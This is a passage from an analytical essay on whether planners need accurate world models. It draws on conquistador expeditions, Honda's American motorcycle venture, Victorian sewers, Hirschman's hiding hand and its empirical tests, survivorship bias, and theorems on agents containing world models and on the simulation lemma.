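If something other than the leaders' planning decided these wars, their mental models mattered less, whether good or bad. Townsend thinks technology mattered most, including ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons. Aztec archers could shoot six times as fast as Spanish gunners, but their arrows rarely pierced metal armour, and a few Spanish horsemen could turn around a losing fight in open country. Ships mattered even more, in her view, because they could keep bringing men, horses and powder. She concludes that if Cortés had failed, some later expedition would have conquered the Aztecs. That would make his success weak evidence about planning, since a large enough advantage can make up for a poor plan.

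Many recent historians put less weight on technology. Covey calls the usual emphasis on Spanish advantages an "uncomfortable legacy" of older, racist accounts, and he describes Incas who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Stefan Rinke, another of the historians Dyck reviews, sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among the peoples of the region, in which groups such as the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards for their own purposes. Restall now thinks even the phrase "native allies" is misleading, since local leaders often initiated the alliances.

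Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been crushed without their allies' armies, but she argues that Spanish technology kept those allies loyal. Many of them left after a serious defeat in which the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards. Historians usually say that they returned because Aztec priests had predicted a victory within eight days and it did not come. Townsend points out that Cortés described their return immediately after the arrival of a ship with powder and crossbows. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from letters that she distrusts elsewhere, and Cortés wanted their recipient, the king, to send more ships.

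Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, probably with Narváez's fleet, and killed Moctezuma's successor within months. In Peru, an epidemic, possibly also smallpox, seems to have killed Huayna Capac and so brought on the Inca civil war. Townsend thinks disease did not decide the war in Mexico, because it struck the Spaniards' allies as well as the Aztecs. It may still have mattered by killing leaders at bad moments. But disease can't explain Albuquerque's victories, since the people of Goa and Malacca had lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese for centuries.

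Of these explanations, the role of local people matters most for how accurate a planner's model must be. If Tlaxcalan lords knew which cities would rebel, where the food was and how the Aztecs fought, Cortés did not need to know all this himself. The coalition had a much better model of Mexico than he did. His contribution was partly to recognise whose knowledge to use, which takes some understanding but much less than an accurate picture of the whole country.

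### Expeditions that failed

Similar men with the same weapons and much the same beliefs also failed badly. In 1528 Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated eight years earlier, landed near Tampa Bay in Florida with about 400 men. His pilots thought the Spanish settlement at Pánuco, in Mexico, was only 10 or 15 leagues away (up to about 50 miles), but it was more than a thousand miles away by the coast. Narváez sent his ships ahead to find a harbour and marched inland with 300 men, because local people had indicated by signs that there was gold at Apalachee. There they found maize and a village of about forty houses. He never saw the ships again. His men ate their horses, built boats and were wrecked along the Gulf coast. Four of the 300 reached Mexico, eight years after landing. One of them, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, wrote that he had argued against sending the ships away, though he was also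 defending his own conduct to the king.

Hernando de Soto had become rich as one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. In 1539 he landed in Florida with over 600 men and more than 200 horses, hoping to find another Peru. He had a good interpreter, Juan Ortiz, a Spaniard who had lived among the local people for about a decade. He used Pizarro's method, seizing one chief after another to get food and porters. This worked for a few days at a time, but each chief ruled only a small area, and none had a treasury like Atahualpa's. Townsend counts de Soto's fights in Alabama among the Spanish victories against the odds, but de Soto found no empire.

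In late 1540, de Soto learned that his supply ships were waiting on the coast, about six days' march away. According to a Portuguese member of the expedition, de Soto told his interpreter, Ortiz, to keep this secret because he had no riches to send back and feared that his men would leave. He marched north instead of going to meet the ships. He died by the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men eventually reached Mexico.

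Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, sailed from Guatemala in 1534 to take the northern part of the Inca empire for himself. His expedition crossed the Andes through deep snow, where many of the Indigenous people he had forced to come with him died, and then found that Almagro had got there first. Dyck describes a recent study in which W. George Lovell calls the expedition a "doomed venture" by a reckless man. Historians can more easily call Alvarado reckless because he failed. Cortés, who succeeded, had also taken a great risk when he scuttled his ships and led 500 men inland against an empire.

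Albuquerque's failure at Aden in March 1513 is a useful comparison with his capture of Malacca less than two years earlier. His men climbed the walls on ladders, which broke under the weight of so many soldiers. Those who had got inside were cut off, and he gave up the same day. When he passed Aden again that summer, its defences were stronger.

| Expedition | Local knowledge | Link to the sea | Local allies | Target | Result |
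|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Mexico | Interpreters and allies | Reinforcements by ship | Very large armies | An empire that others resented | Took it on the second attempt |
| Pizarro, Peru | Interpreters and two earlier voyages | Reinforcements from Panama | Peoples hostile to Atahualpa | An empire just after a civil war | Took it on the third expedition |
| Albuquerque, Malacca | A prisoner and merchants | His own fleet | Some merchants | One port | Took it on the second assault |
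| Albuquerque, Aden | No known help from inside | His own fleet | None | One walled port | Failed |
| Narváez, Florida | Signs only | Lost his ships | None | An empire that did not exist | Nearly everyone died |
| De Soto, Florida and beyond | A good interpreter | Chose not to meet his ships | A few, briefly | An empire that did not exist | Half of the men died |

Narváez had the least accurate model of anyone in this section, and his errors contributed greatly to his downfall. De Soto knew more than Pizarro had known when he started and had about four times as many men as Pizarro took to Cajamarca, but he was looking for something that wasn't there. At Aden, Albuquerque faced a harder target and his ladders broke, though better information might have warned him about the walls. Luck also helped the winners. Narváez sailed to Mexico to arrest Cortés, but hundreds of his soldiers joined Cortés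 instead.

Some failed leaders had models no worse than those of the successful ones. Columbus's mistake about Japan was as basic as Narváez's mistake about Pánuco, but land happened to lie in Columbus's path. The table covers only expeditions that left good records, not those that vanished, so it can suggest what separated success from failure but not how often either happened.

### Which errors the leaders survived

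False beliefs did the least harm when the leader's tasks did not depend on them. Cortés and Pizarro's companions called temples "mosques" but still found the gold inside. Albuquerque's belief in Prester John did not make his fleet sail any worse. Columbus believed Cuba was China and wasted days searching for its king, but he could still chart the coast and sail home.

Some leaders also survived serious errors because they could still retreat and try again when they discovered them. Pizarro learned about Peru from two unsuccessful voyages, and Albuquerque lost Goa and retook it within the year. Cortés's plan to govern through Moctezuma failed with terrible loss of life, but he could flee to Tlaxcala and receive more soldiers through a port. He took great care to keep that route open, even though he had scuttled his ships. All three men misjudged the situation at first but had enough supplies,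 allies and time to make a second plan.

The errors that ruined expeditions concerned food, the way home, or whether the prize existed. They were hard to correct because the leader had given up his means of retreat, as Narváez did when he sent away his ships, or refused to use it, as de Soto did when he turned north. Columbus's error about the width of the ocean was similarly hard to correct. Before he sailed, he had no way of checking it that he was willing to accept, and by the time the voyage could have proved him wrong, his ships would have been too far out to get home.

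## Firms and large projects, with the failures counted

Nobody knows how many expeditions set out with false beliefs and vanished. Companies and public works leave better records, and researchers have sometimes counted their failures along with their successes. Two famous successes come first because they show how a false belief can lead to a good result, though not how often it does.

### Honda's small motorcycles

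Honda opened an American subsidiary in 1959 and within a few years was the largest seller of motorcycles in the country. British manufacturers lost much of their American market, and BSA, once the world's leading maker, collapsed in 1973. The British government asked the Boston Consulting Group what the industry could do next. The group's report, *Strategy alternatives for the British motorcycle industry* (1975), attributed Honda's success to a deliberate strategy in which large sales of small motorcycles in Japan let Honda automate its factories and then use its low costs to win foreign markets.

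The consultants were applying their own "experience curve", a rule of thumb that the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time a firm doubles the total number it has ever made. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, a firm that has made eight times as many motorcycles as its rival (three doublings) can make each one for about half as much, since 0.8<sup>3</sup> is 0.51.

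Richard Pascale, a business professor, interviewed six of the Honda executives responsible for the American venture and published a very different account in 1984. They told him they had arrived with no real strategy beyond seeing whether they could sell something. They divided their initial stock equally among four models, from the 50cc Super Cub to a 305cc machine, so most of the money was in the larger ones. The company's founder, Soichiro Honda, was especially confident about those because he thought their handlebars looked like the eyebrows of the Buddha.

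In 1960 Honda's large motorcycles began to leak oil and wear out their clutches, because Americans rode farther and faster than the Japanese did. The managers had been running errands around Los Angeles on Super Cubs, and people kept asking about the bikes. The managers had held the small bike back for fear of looking silly to serious motorcyclists, but with the large ones failing, they needed something to sell. The Super Cub sold well, often in sports shops rather than motorcycle dealerships.

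Honda's forecasts were poor too. According to Yu's *The Revolutionary Approach Honda Took to Rise Above Competition*, the company hoped for a tenth of a market it estimated at 550,000 motorcycles a year, growing by 5% annually. At that rate the market would have reached about 1.2 million by 1975. It reached 5 million, largely because of small bikes like the Super Cub.

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg took Pascale's account as proof that good strategies often emerge from experience rather than analysis. Michael Goold, who had worked on the consultants' report, replied that the consultants had to tell an industry in crisis what to do, not write a history. He also thought that "try something and learn" was poor advice for a firm that couldn't afford many failures. Mintzberg answered that a manager who read the report would shut himself in his office and analyse his competitors, which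 is not how Honda found its product. He said managers should put themselves where the market can surprise them, but that he wasn't recommending random experiments.

Richard Rumelt, a professor of strategy, took a middle position in the same exchange. He accepted that the cost advantages were real, but thought observers credit firms with coherent strategies much more often than firms have them. He added that he could teach a designer of great engines all the strategy they needed in a few days, and that teaching a strategist to design engines would take far longer.

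Rumelt's remark points to what Honda had got right. Its managers were wrong about which product would sell, who would buy it and how large the market was. But the company knew how to make good, cheap engines, and its engineers in Japan fixed the gasket and the clutch within about a month. More than half of the motorcycles it sold in 1959 were Super Cubs, so it also knew how to make and sell the small bike at home. *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda (1948-1974)* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) offers a third account, in which the managers relied on precedent rather than on a worked-out plan or pure improvisation.

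John Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, thinks "there is no true story" and that it's pointless to argue about one, since every school of strategy has found its own theory in Honda. Mair, in *Learning from Japan*, reviews these competing interpretations at length. Kay is probably right that a manager could learn the same lesson from any of them, but the accounts conflict less than the argument suggests. The consultants explained why Honda could undercut its rivals, and Pascale explained how it discovered what Americans wanted. That discovery took about a year and put little at risk, since the Japanese government had let Honda invest only $250,000 in the venture.

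### The sewers and the smell

Most Victorian officials believed that disease came from foul air, or miasma. Edwin Chadwick, the leading campaigner for public health in the 1840s, said that "all smell is disease". But cholera spreads mainly through water contaminated with the faeces of infected people.

Chadwick acted on his theory as a member of the commission in charge of London's sewers. He had the city's cesspools emptied into the Thames to get rid of the smell, according to *Cholera in Westminster* (Cholera and the Thames). Many Londoners drank from the river. Cholera then killed about 14,000 people, more than in any earlier outbreak. Chadwick's decision almost certainly made the epidemic worse, because it put the waste of infected people into the drinking water. But *Cholera in Westminster* goes too far in blaming the decision for all these deaths, because cholera was spreading across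 Europe and would have killed many Londoners anyway.

During an 1854 cholera outbreak in Soho, the doctor John Snow gathered evidence that the disease was waterborne, but most officials did not accept it. In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames stank so badly that Members of Parliament could hardly work beside it, and Parliament quickly funded a new sewer system by the engineer Joseph Bazalgette. According to the Museum of London's *Disease X*, workers built nearly 2,000 km of sewers and four major pumping stations over the next 20 years. The main sewers caught the waste before it reached the river in the city and released it well downstream, to the east.

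The historian Lee Jackson told Gizmodo that the sewers "undoubtedly saved London from further epidemics", although their builders were trying to prevent miasma. The last large outbreak, in 1866, supports this because it was concentrated in the East End, the one part of London the new system did not yet serve. But the East End's water company had also been supplying contaminated water, and Parliament had already made the water companies stop drawing from the tidal Thames. Pearce, in *Epidemic cholera and Joseph William Bazalgette*, credits both the sewers and the discovery that cholera was waterborne. The Historical Association says cholera had disappeared by the 1890s.

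The miasma theory could work because the waste that smelled also carried the disease, so removing the smell removed both. But the theory didn't cover drinking water, so people relying on it had no warning about where to put the waste. In the 1840s, Chadwick followed the theory to get rid of the smell from cesspools and polluted the river, which Parliament then cleaned up on the same theory in 1858 because the river smelled. Nobody who reasoned only from miasma could have told the harmful plan from the helpful one. The deaths that followed Chadwick's plan changed few minds, since there were always other smells to blame.

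### Hirschman's hiding hand

In *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that ignorance regularly helps people succeed. His main example was the Karnaphuli paper mill, which opened in 1953 in what is now Bangladesh to make paper from the bamboo forests upriver. A few years later the bamboo that supplied 85% of its raw material flowered and died, as it does once every 50 to 70 years. The dead stems fell apart as they travelled down the river, and new ones would take years to grow. The managers imported pulp, organised people to collect bamboo from villages across the region, cut other timber and began testing faster-growing plants. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners intended.

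He believed such rescues had a common cause. People can't count on a good idea before they have had it, so they underestimate their ability to solve problems. If they foresaw every difficulty, they would turn down projects they could complete. It is therefore useful for them to underestimate the difficulties by about the same amount. He called this the hiding hand, after Adam Smith's invisible hand.

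Hirschman thought the hiding hand works only if the difficulties appear late, when people have already spent too much to give up. He compared two British colonial projects in East Africa that ran into financial trouble at about the same time. Officials abandoned a scheme to grow groundnuts after a few years. The Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda lacked customers because the expected industrial boom never came, but its managers built transmission lines and sold power to Kenya and smaller Ugandan towns. The conquistadors' case was nearly the opposite, since they did best when they could retreat. Being unable to retreat can force people to look for a solution, but that helps only if a solution exists.

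Hirschman admitted that the power station's survival did not prove it had been a good investment, and that people have to be "rather lucky" for the hiding hand to lead them into problems they can solve. He also noticed that people who stumble into success tend to retell the story as though they had foreseen the difficulties. Honda's executives told Pascale that they had not foreseen theirs, which is some reason to believe them.

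Hirschman's evidence came from 11 World Bank projects, and he had not chosen his examples neutrally. Flyvbjerg reports in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* that many of the managers Hirschman interviewed had told him their projects had failed. Hirschman later admitted to a colleague that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes, but he did not tell his readers. The paper mill also did badly in the end. Flyvbjerg (2018) points out in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* that even one of Hirschman's defenders calls it "a disastrous development failure".

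### Two thousand projects

*The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies major projects, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, was the first large test. It covered 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein divided each project's actual cost by its forecast cost, and its actual first-year use, such as traffic or electricity generated, by its forecast use. They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, use should usually exceed its forecast by more than cost does.

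On average, the projects cost 39% more and were used 10% less than forecast. Railways cost 40% more and carried 34% fewer passengers, while dams cost nearly twice as much as planned. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had both cost and benefit figures for only 327 projects. In 22% of these, benefits overran by more than costs, as the hiding hand requires. They attributed the other 78% to the "malevolent hiding hand", their name for a broad version of the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to expect their plans to go better than similar past plans. They also found no clear fall in cost overruns over the decades, although Hirschman had expected planners to learn from their narrow escapes.

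Flyvbjerg and Sunstein think the true picture is probably worse, because people rarely publish figures for badly run projects. But 78% is not a failure rate, because their definition of malevolent includes a project that exactly met its forecasts for cost and use, since its benefits did not overrun by more than its costs. A project can also miss both forecasts and still be worth building. If planners expected benefits worth twice the cost, and the project costs 39% more than planned and delivers 10% less, its benefits are still about 1.3 times its cost. On these averages, a project's benefits fall below its cost only if its planners had forecast benefits of less than about 1.5 times the cost.

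### The reply from World Bank projects

Lavagnon Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called this test of Hirschman's hiding hand a straw man. He objected that Hirschman had devised the idea partly as an argument against cost-benefit analysis, and that comparing forecasts with early results leaves out the rest of a project's life, its unintended effects and how its managers solve problems.

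Ika asked World Bank supervisors to think of a finished or nearly finished project and rate it on a seven-point scale. He counted a project as a case of the hiding hand if its managers ran it badly but it succeeded, and as a case of the planning fallacy if they ran it badly and it failed. Of 161 projects, 13% fitted the hiding hand, 3% fitted the planning fallacy and 84% fitted neither, so his results do not show that the hiding hand is typical.

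Flyvbjerg replied that supervisors remember their own projects too kindly and have an interest in calling them successes. He also complained that Ika had counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, which favours success even if people answer at random. It does, but the effect is small. With random answers, 3/7 × 4/7, or 24%, of projects would fit the hiding hand and 3/7 × 3/7, or 18%, the planning fallacy, a ratio of four to three. Ika found four to one. The objection about memory and self-interest is much stronger.

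Flyvbjerg cited a review of transport projects which found that wider effects, where they exist, typically add 10% to 20% to the benefits. That would make up the shortfall only for projects that were already close to breaking even. He also argued that when fewer people than expected use a project in its first year, use tends to stay below expectations.

*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023), a later study, measured benefits over the whole life of 43 dams completed between 1977 and 2015. It valued each dam's electricity over 40 years at what it would have cost to generate the same amount from fossil fuels. On average, costs were about 50% higher than forecast, and benefits were more than 80% higher. Fourteen dams had cost overruns of more than 10% but still produced benefits greater than their costs,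 while nine had cost overruns and lost money.

| | Infrastructure worldwide | Survey of supervisors | World Bank dams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects behind the shares | 327 | 161 | 43 |
| Measure of benefits | First-year use against forecast | Supervisors' recollections | Value of electricity over 40 years |
| Hiding hand | 22% | 13% | 33% |
| Planning fallacy | 78% | 3% | 21% |
| Neither | None, by definition | 84% | 47% |

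The shares differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things. Flyvbjerg sorted every project into one of two groups, while the other two tests left out projects that went to plan. The samples also differ. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins warn that the World Bank assesses its projects more carefully than most funders do, and that the planning fallacy might dominate among poorly assessed projects. Parra López similarly finds that development banks forecast their projects' results fairly accurately, in sharp contrast to earlier evidence on national governments, and suggests this is because the banks separate the people who assess a project from those who promote it.

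### Whether the ignorance helped

When a project overruns and still succeeds, its planners were wrong, but their error may not have helped. In the dam study, about 18 of the 20 dams without a large cost overrun paid for themselves, compared with 14 of the 23 with one. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins credit the 14 successes to the managers' ingenuity, but did not observe it. A rise in fuel prices could also explain them, since it would have made the electricity more valuable than expected.

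Ika's own later work suggests that optimism does harm on average. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins describe a study by Ika and Simon Feeny of about 2,800 World Bank projects. The study found that over-optimism affected around 60% of the projects and made satisfactory performance 17% to 20% less likely.

Hirschman's argument also depends on two errors cancelling out. A planner who correctly forecast costs and benefits would have approved the 14 successful dams, whose benefits exceeded their costs, and rejected the nine that overran and lost a total of $2.3 billion. Ignorance of the costs helps only a planner who also underestimates the benefits. For that planner, correcting only one error could lead to a worse decision, much as Kempton feared that teaching people how a thermostat works might make them stop turning it down at night. So correcting part of a planner's model doesn't necessarily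 improve their decisions, even though a planner who is right about everything relevant will do best.

None of these datasets includes projects that planners turned down because the difficulties looked too great. Hirschman's main worry was that such projects would never start, so his claim about missed opportunities remains untested. Testing it would require estimating how well the rejected projects would have gone, which is much harder than looking up the cost of a finished railway.

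### Why the survivors give bad advice

Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) explains how missing failures can mislead people who learn from other organisations. Failed firms disappear and the business press writes mostly about successful ones, so risky practices look better than they are, even if they have no effect on average performance.

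Suppose 100 firms follow a safe practice and each earns 5% on its capital. Another 100 follow a risky practice, and half earn 25% while the other half lose 15% and go bankrupt. Both groups average 5%. But someone who looks only at the firms still in business will find safe ones earning 5% and risky ones earning 25%, and may advise everyone to take more risks. If confident false beliefs lead founders to take such risks, then surveys of surviving firms will make those beliefs look helpful.

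More facts about each firm would not necessarily solve this, because people describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it ended. Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people tend to see a decision as visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it doesn't, although random events outside the managers' control also affect the result. Japan had more than a hundred motorcycle makers in the early 1950s, and Honda was one of only four large ones left a few decades later. Few people have interviewed executives of the makers that did not survive about their plans.

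Studying only successful firms can hide the value of an accurate model. Suppose that 1,000 firms start with crude mental models of their market and 5% succeed, while 100 firms start with careful models and 20% succeed. The careful firms succeed four times as often, but they account for only 20 of the 70 successes. Someone who studies only those 70 firms will find that 71% had crude models, and may conclude that careful thinking makes little difference.

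The observer could discover the mistake without studying each failure, as long as they knew what share of the firms started with crude models. Crude firms were 91% of the firms that started but only 71% of those that succeeded, so they succeeded less often than careful firms. Most success stories leave out the first figure.

If the 50 crude successes happened, they would refute the strict version of the accuracy requirement, while the gap between 5% and 20% would support the weaker claim that accuracy greatly improves the odds. But firms that plan carefully may also have more money or more experienced founders, which could explain the gap. Only randomised experiments like the start-up trials can rule this out.

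Accuracy also takes time and money. If one careful attempt takes as much of both as four crude ones, a firm could make four crude attempts instead. Its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 18.5%, close to the careful firm's 20%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the firm survives each failure. A firm that stakes everything on its first crude plan has only a 5% chance.

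## Mathematical results on how accurate a planner's model must be

Examples can't show that a planner *must* have an accurate model, because an untried method might succeed without one. A mathematical proof can show it, for worlds and agents that meet the proof's assumptions. The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, is not such a proof. As Richens and colleagues point out, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller always responds to the same situation in the same way. People sometimes cite it as proof that anything that controls a system must in some sense be a model of it, but a controller that did the same thing in every situation could meet the theorem's condition, and few people would say that it contained a model.

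Their own theorem is much stronger.

### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

The theorem concerns an agent in a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses one of at least two actions. The world then moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. *P* stands for one of these transition probabilities, such as the chance that a door opens when a robot pushes it. The probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

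A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a failure rate of *δ* if it achieves every goal up to depth *n* at least (1 − *δ*) times as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would complete a repair half the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must complete it at least 45% of the time. So an agent with a low failure rate may still fail often if the goals are hard.

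Richens and colleagues extract the agent's model by giving it goals that work like bets. Suppose the door opens on 70% of pushes, and the robot must push it ten times, returning to the same starting state before each push. The robot's first action, taken before any push, commits it to one of two bets, either that the door will open at most *k* times or that it will open more than *k* times. The robot wins if its bet is right.

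The best possible agent bets on "more than" when *k* is 6, because the door opens more than six times with probability 65%, and switches to "at most" when *k* is 7, because the door opens at most seven times with probability 62%. An observer who sees the switch at seven out of ten can estimate that the door opens 70% of the time. An agent with *δ* = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the wrong bet at either value of *k* is much less than 90% as likely to win as the right one. An agent with *δ* = 0.5 could switch anywhere from six to eight. By repeating this procedure for every state, action and outcome, the observer gets a complete world model from the agent's choices alone.

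The estimate for each transition probability satisfies

|estimate − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The opening bet, each push and each outcome all count as sub-goals, so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21. The table gives the largest possible error for three kinds of case.

| Goal depth *n* | Attempts per bet | *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 | *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.9 | *P* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.1 |
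|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

Richens and colleagues say that even agents with a high failure rate need accurate models, and the column for *δ* = 0.9 shows why. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but does so on every goal up to depth 1,001, must have a model that is accurate to within 0.07.

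The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. If an alarm goes off once in every 100 attempts, the possible error at depth 101 is larger than that probability. In 50 attempts the alarm will most likely never go off, so an agent that thought it couldn't go off would place the same bets as one that knew the true figure. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents can leave such events out of their models. An agent planning something dangerous might care a lot about a 1% chance of discovery, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent would have to know about it.

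They also prove that agents whose goals are all one step away need no world model. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but it would choose the same action whether that action worked 60% of the time or 99%.

### Agents that act at random or know only part of the world

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the whole state of the world and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, dropped both assumptions. An agent that partly randomises its choices still has to favour the likelier bet, so an observer can base an estimate on the point where its preference changes, though this estimate is less precise. For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.59 at depth 11, 0.12 at depth 101 and 0.03 at depth 1,001. The method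 also works only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that placed every bet by tossing a coin would win at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also found that a much smaller set of goals is enough, at least for agents that don't randomise. The observer can ask the agent to bet on either a run of successes or a run of failures. If the door opens 80% of the time, seven openings in a row (21%) are slightly likelier than a failure on the first push (20%), but eight in a row (17%) are less likely. If an agent that always picks the likelier bet switches at that point, the probability must lie between 0.796 and 0.812. This strengthens the case for the accuracy requirement, because the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

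The result for agents that can't see the whole state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so the agent can satisfy them by wandering at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It only has to know which bet is more likely to win. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing how the world works. Cifuentes thinks a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

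*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxed a different assumption, that the agent does well on every goal. The agent only has to do well on average over the bets, and it may randomise. But the guarantee is weaker in one respect, because the bound on the average error never falls below the agent's average failure rate, however deep the goals are. If the agent falls 10% short on average, the proof can't guarantee an average error smaller than 0.1.

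Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent without memory, which chooses from the current state and goal alone, cannot keep the same failure rate however many sub-goals it must achieve in a row. For example, if an agent achieves some sub-goal 95% as often as the best possible agent, it will achieve a goal that needs fifty such successes in a row only 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, as often. Richens and colleagues write that if an agent keeps to any fixed failure rate below 1, its model must become arbitrarily accurate as the goals get deeper. That is correct, but an imperfect agent without memory will exceed that failure rate at some depth.

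Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. If an agent does nearly as well as possible on the bets about a particular transition, its choices reveal an accurate estimate of that transition. If it does badly, its model can't be inferred from its behaviour, because the same bad choices would look good under some false model of the world. In a simulated maze with 625 positions, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when those steps depended on transitions that had passed the test. It got stuck in loops on a similar task that depended on transitions that had failed. To use the test, the tester must already know the transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it.

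In their account, an agent often succeeds with a completely wrong model of the parts of the world that don't matter to its task. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly proves that agents competent across a set of related tasks must have a partial world model with limited error.

### Goals and worlds that the theorem leaves out

A planner with a single goal doesn't have to predict every part of the world accurately. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much can be learned about the world from the behaviour of such an agent. They represent its goal as a score that depends on which state it is in, and assume that it always takes the best action for maximising that score. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about the world, and then learns which action the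 agent takes in every state, gains exactly *N* log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits of information about the world, where *N* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. (One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) This is because picking the right one of *m* actions takes log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits, and the agent has to do so in each of the *N* states.

In a world with 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full model of the same world contains 1,900 independent probabilities, so even one yes-or-no fact about each would take 1,900 bits. Most information about how the world works is therefore absent from the behaviour of an agent with one goal, even a perfect agent. A planner that only has to succeed once, and can do worse than the best possible agent, needs even less information, because it needs good actions only in the states it reaches. But the result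 measures only the information in the finished plan, and the planner may need to know more than that to work out which actions are good.

The long-horizon goals in the proof by Richens and colleagues are also unlike most long plans. A goal of depth 1,001 consists of 500 attempts at the same action, because distinguishing a 50% chance from a 52% chance takes many repetitions. A plan to build a factory may have as many steps but repeat few of them. An agent could be good at plans like that and poor at the goals in the proof, and then the theorem would not apply to it. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

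The bets also take away the benefit of feedback. The agent commits itself with its first action, so pushing a door a few times to find out how often it opens doesn't help. Many practical goals would let it push first and decide afterwards. Real plans do include commitments made in ignorance, but a planner can often postpone them or keep them small, as in Honda's American venture.

The proof assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state, which excludes death, bankruptcy and permanent shutdown. It therefore doesn't show that a planner needs an accurate model in worlds where some steps allow only one attempt, although the case for needing one seems strongest there.

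Finally, the model an observer extracts from an agent's choices need not match anything the agent believes or would say. Richens and colleagues state that they recover how the world really works, as encoded in those choices, and that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses this information to plan. By the theorem's standard, the ball-catchers who gave wrong explanations of how they ran could still have an accurate model of a ball's flight. The theorem is therefore compatible with false stated theories, which make up much of the human evidence.

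### How an error grows with the length of a plan

One can also start with a slightly wrong model and work out how much the error can hurt an agent's performance, rather than start with a competent agent and work out what it must know. The standard result of this kind in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, is the simulation lemma.

Suppose that a planner can earn up to one point per step, and that its model's probabilities for what happens next overlap with the true ones by 99%. At each step, then, the world surprises the planner at most 1% of the time. In a ten-step plan, a surprise after the first step can affect the nine remaining points, so it adds at most 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 to the expected error. A surprise one step later can affect eight points, and so on. The total is

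0.01 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 0.45 points out of 10

For a plan of *H* steps with an error of *ε* per step, the same sum gives a bound of *εH*(*H* − 1)/2. With *ε* = 0.01, the bound for 100 steps is 49.5 points out of 100, which is 110 times the bound for 10 steps.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this sum exaggerates the danger over long horizons because it counts the same probability of disaster more than once. A planner that has already lost everything can't lose it again. The chance of getting through *t* steps without a surprise is at least 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>, and adding up the shortfall from 1 at each step gives the true worst case:

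*H* − (1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*H*</sup>) / *ε*

This comes to 0.44 points for ten steps and 36.6 for 100. The worst case occurs if, for example, the planner expects to earn a point at every step, but each step has a 1% chance of a breakdown that permanently ends its earnings.

These figures measure how wrong the planner can be about the score of a given plan. If the planner uses the faulty model to choose a plan, its choice can score below the best plan by up to twice that error, because the model may overrate a bad plan and underrate a good one.

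The worst case assumes that a surprise does permanent damage. If the planner can instead notice a surprise and recover within five steps, each surprise lowers its score by at most five points. It meets at most one surprise per 100 steps on average, so its expected loss is at most 5 points out of 100. Over 1,000 steps the expected loss is at most 50 points, which is still 5%. With permanent damage, the loss over 1,000 steps can reach about 900 points. So a 1% error leads to very large losses over a long plan only if the planner can't recover from surprises.

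### Errors that change no decision

An error also does no harm if it leaves the planner's choice unchanged. If the model is never wrong by more than 0.44 points about any ten-step plan, the planner will still pick the best plan whenever that plan beats all the others by more than 0.88 points.

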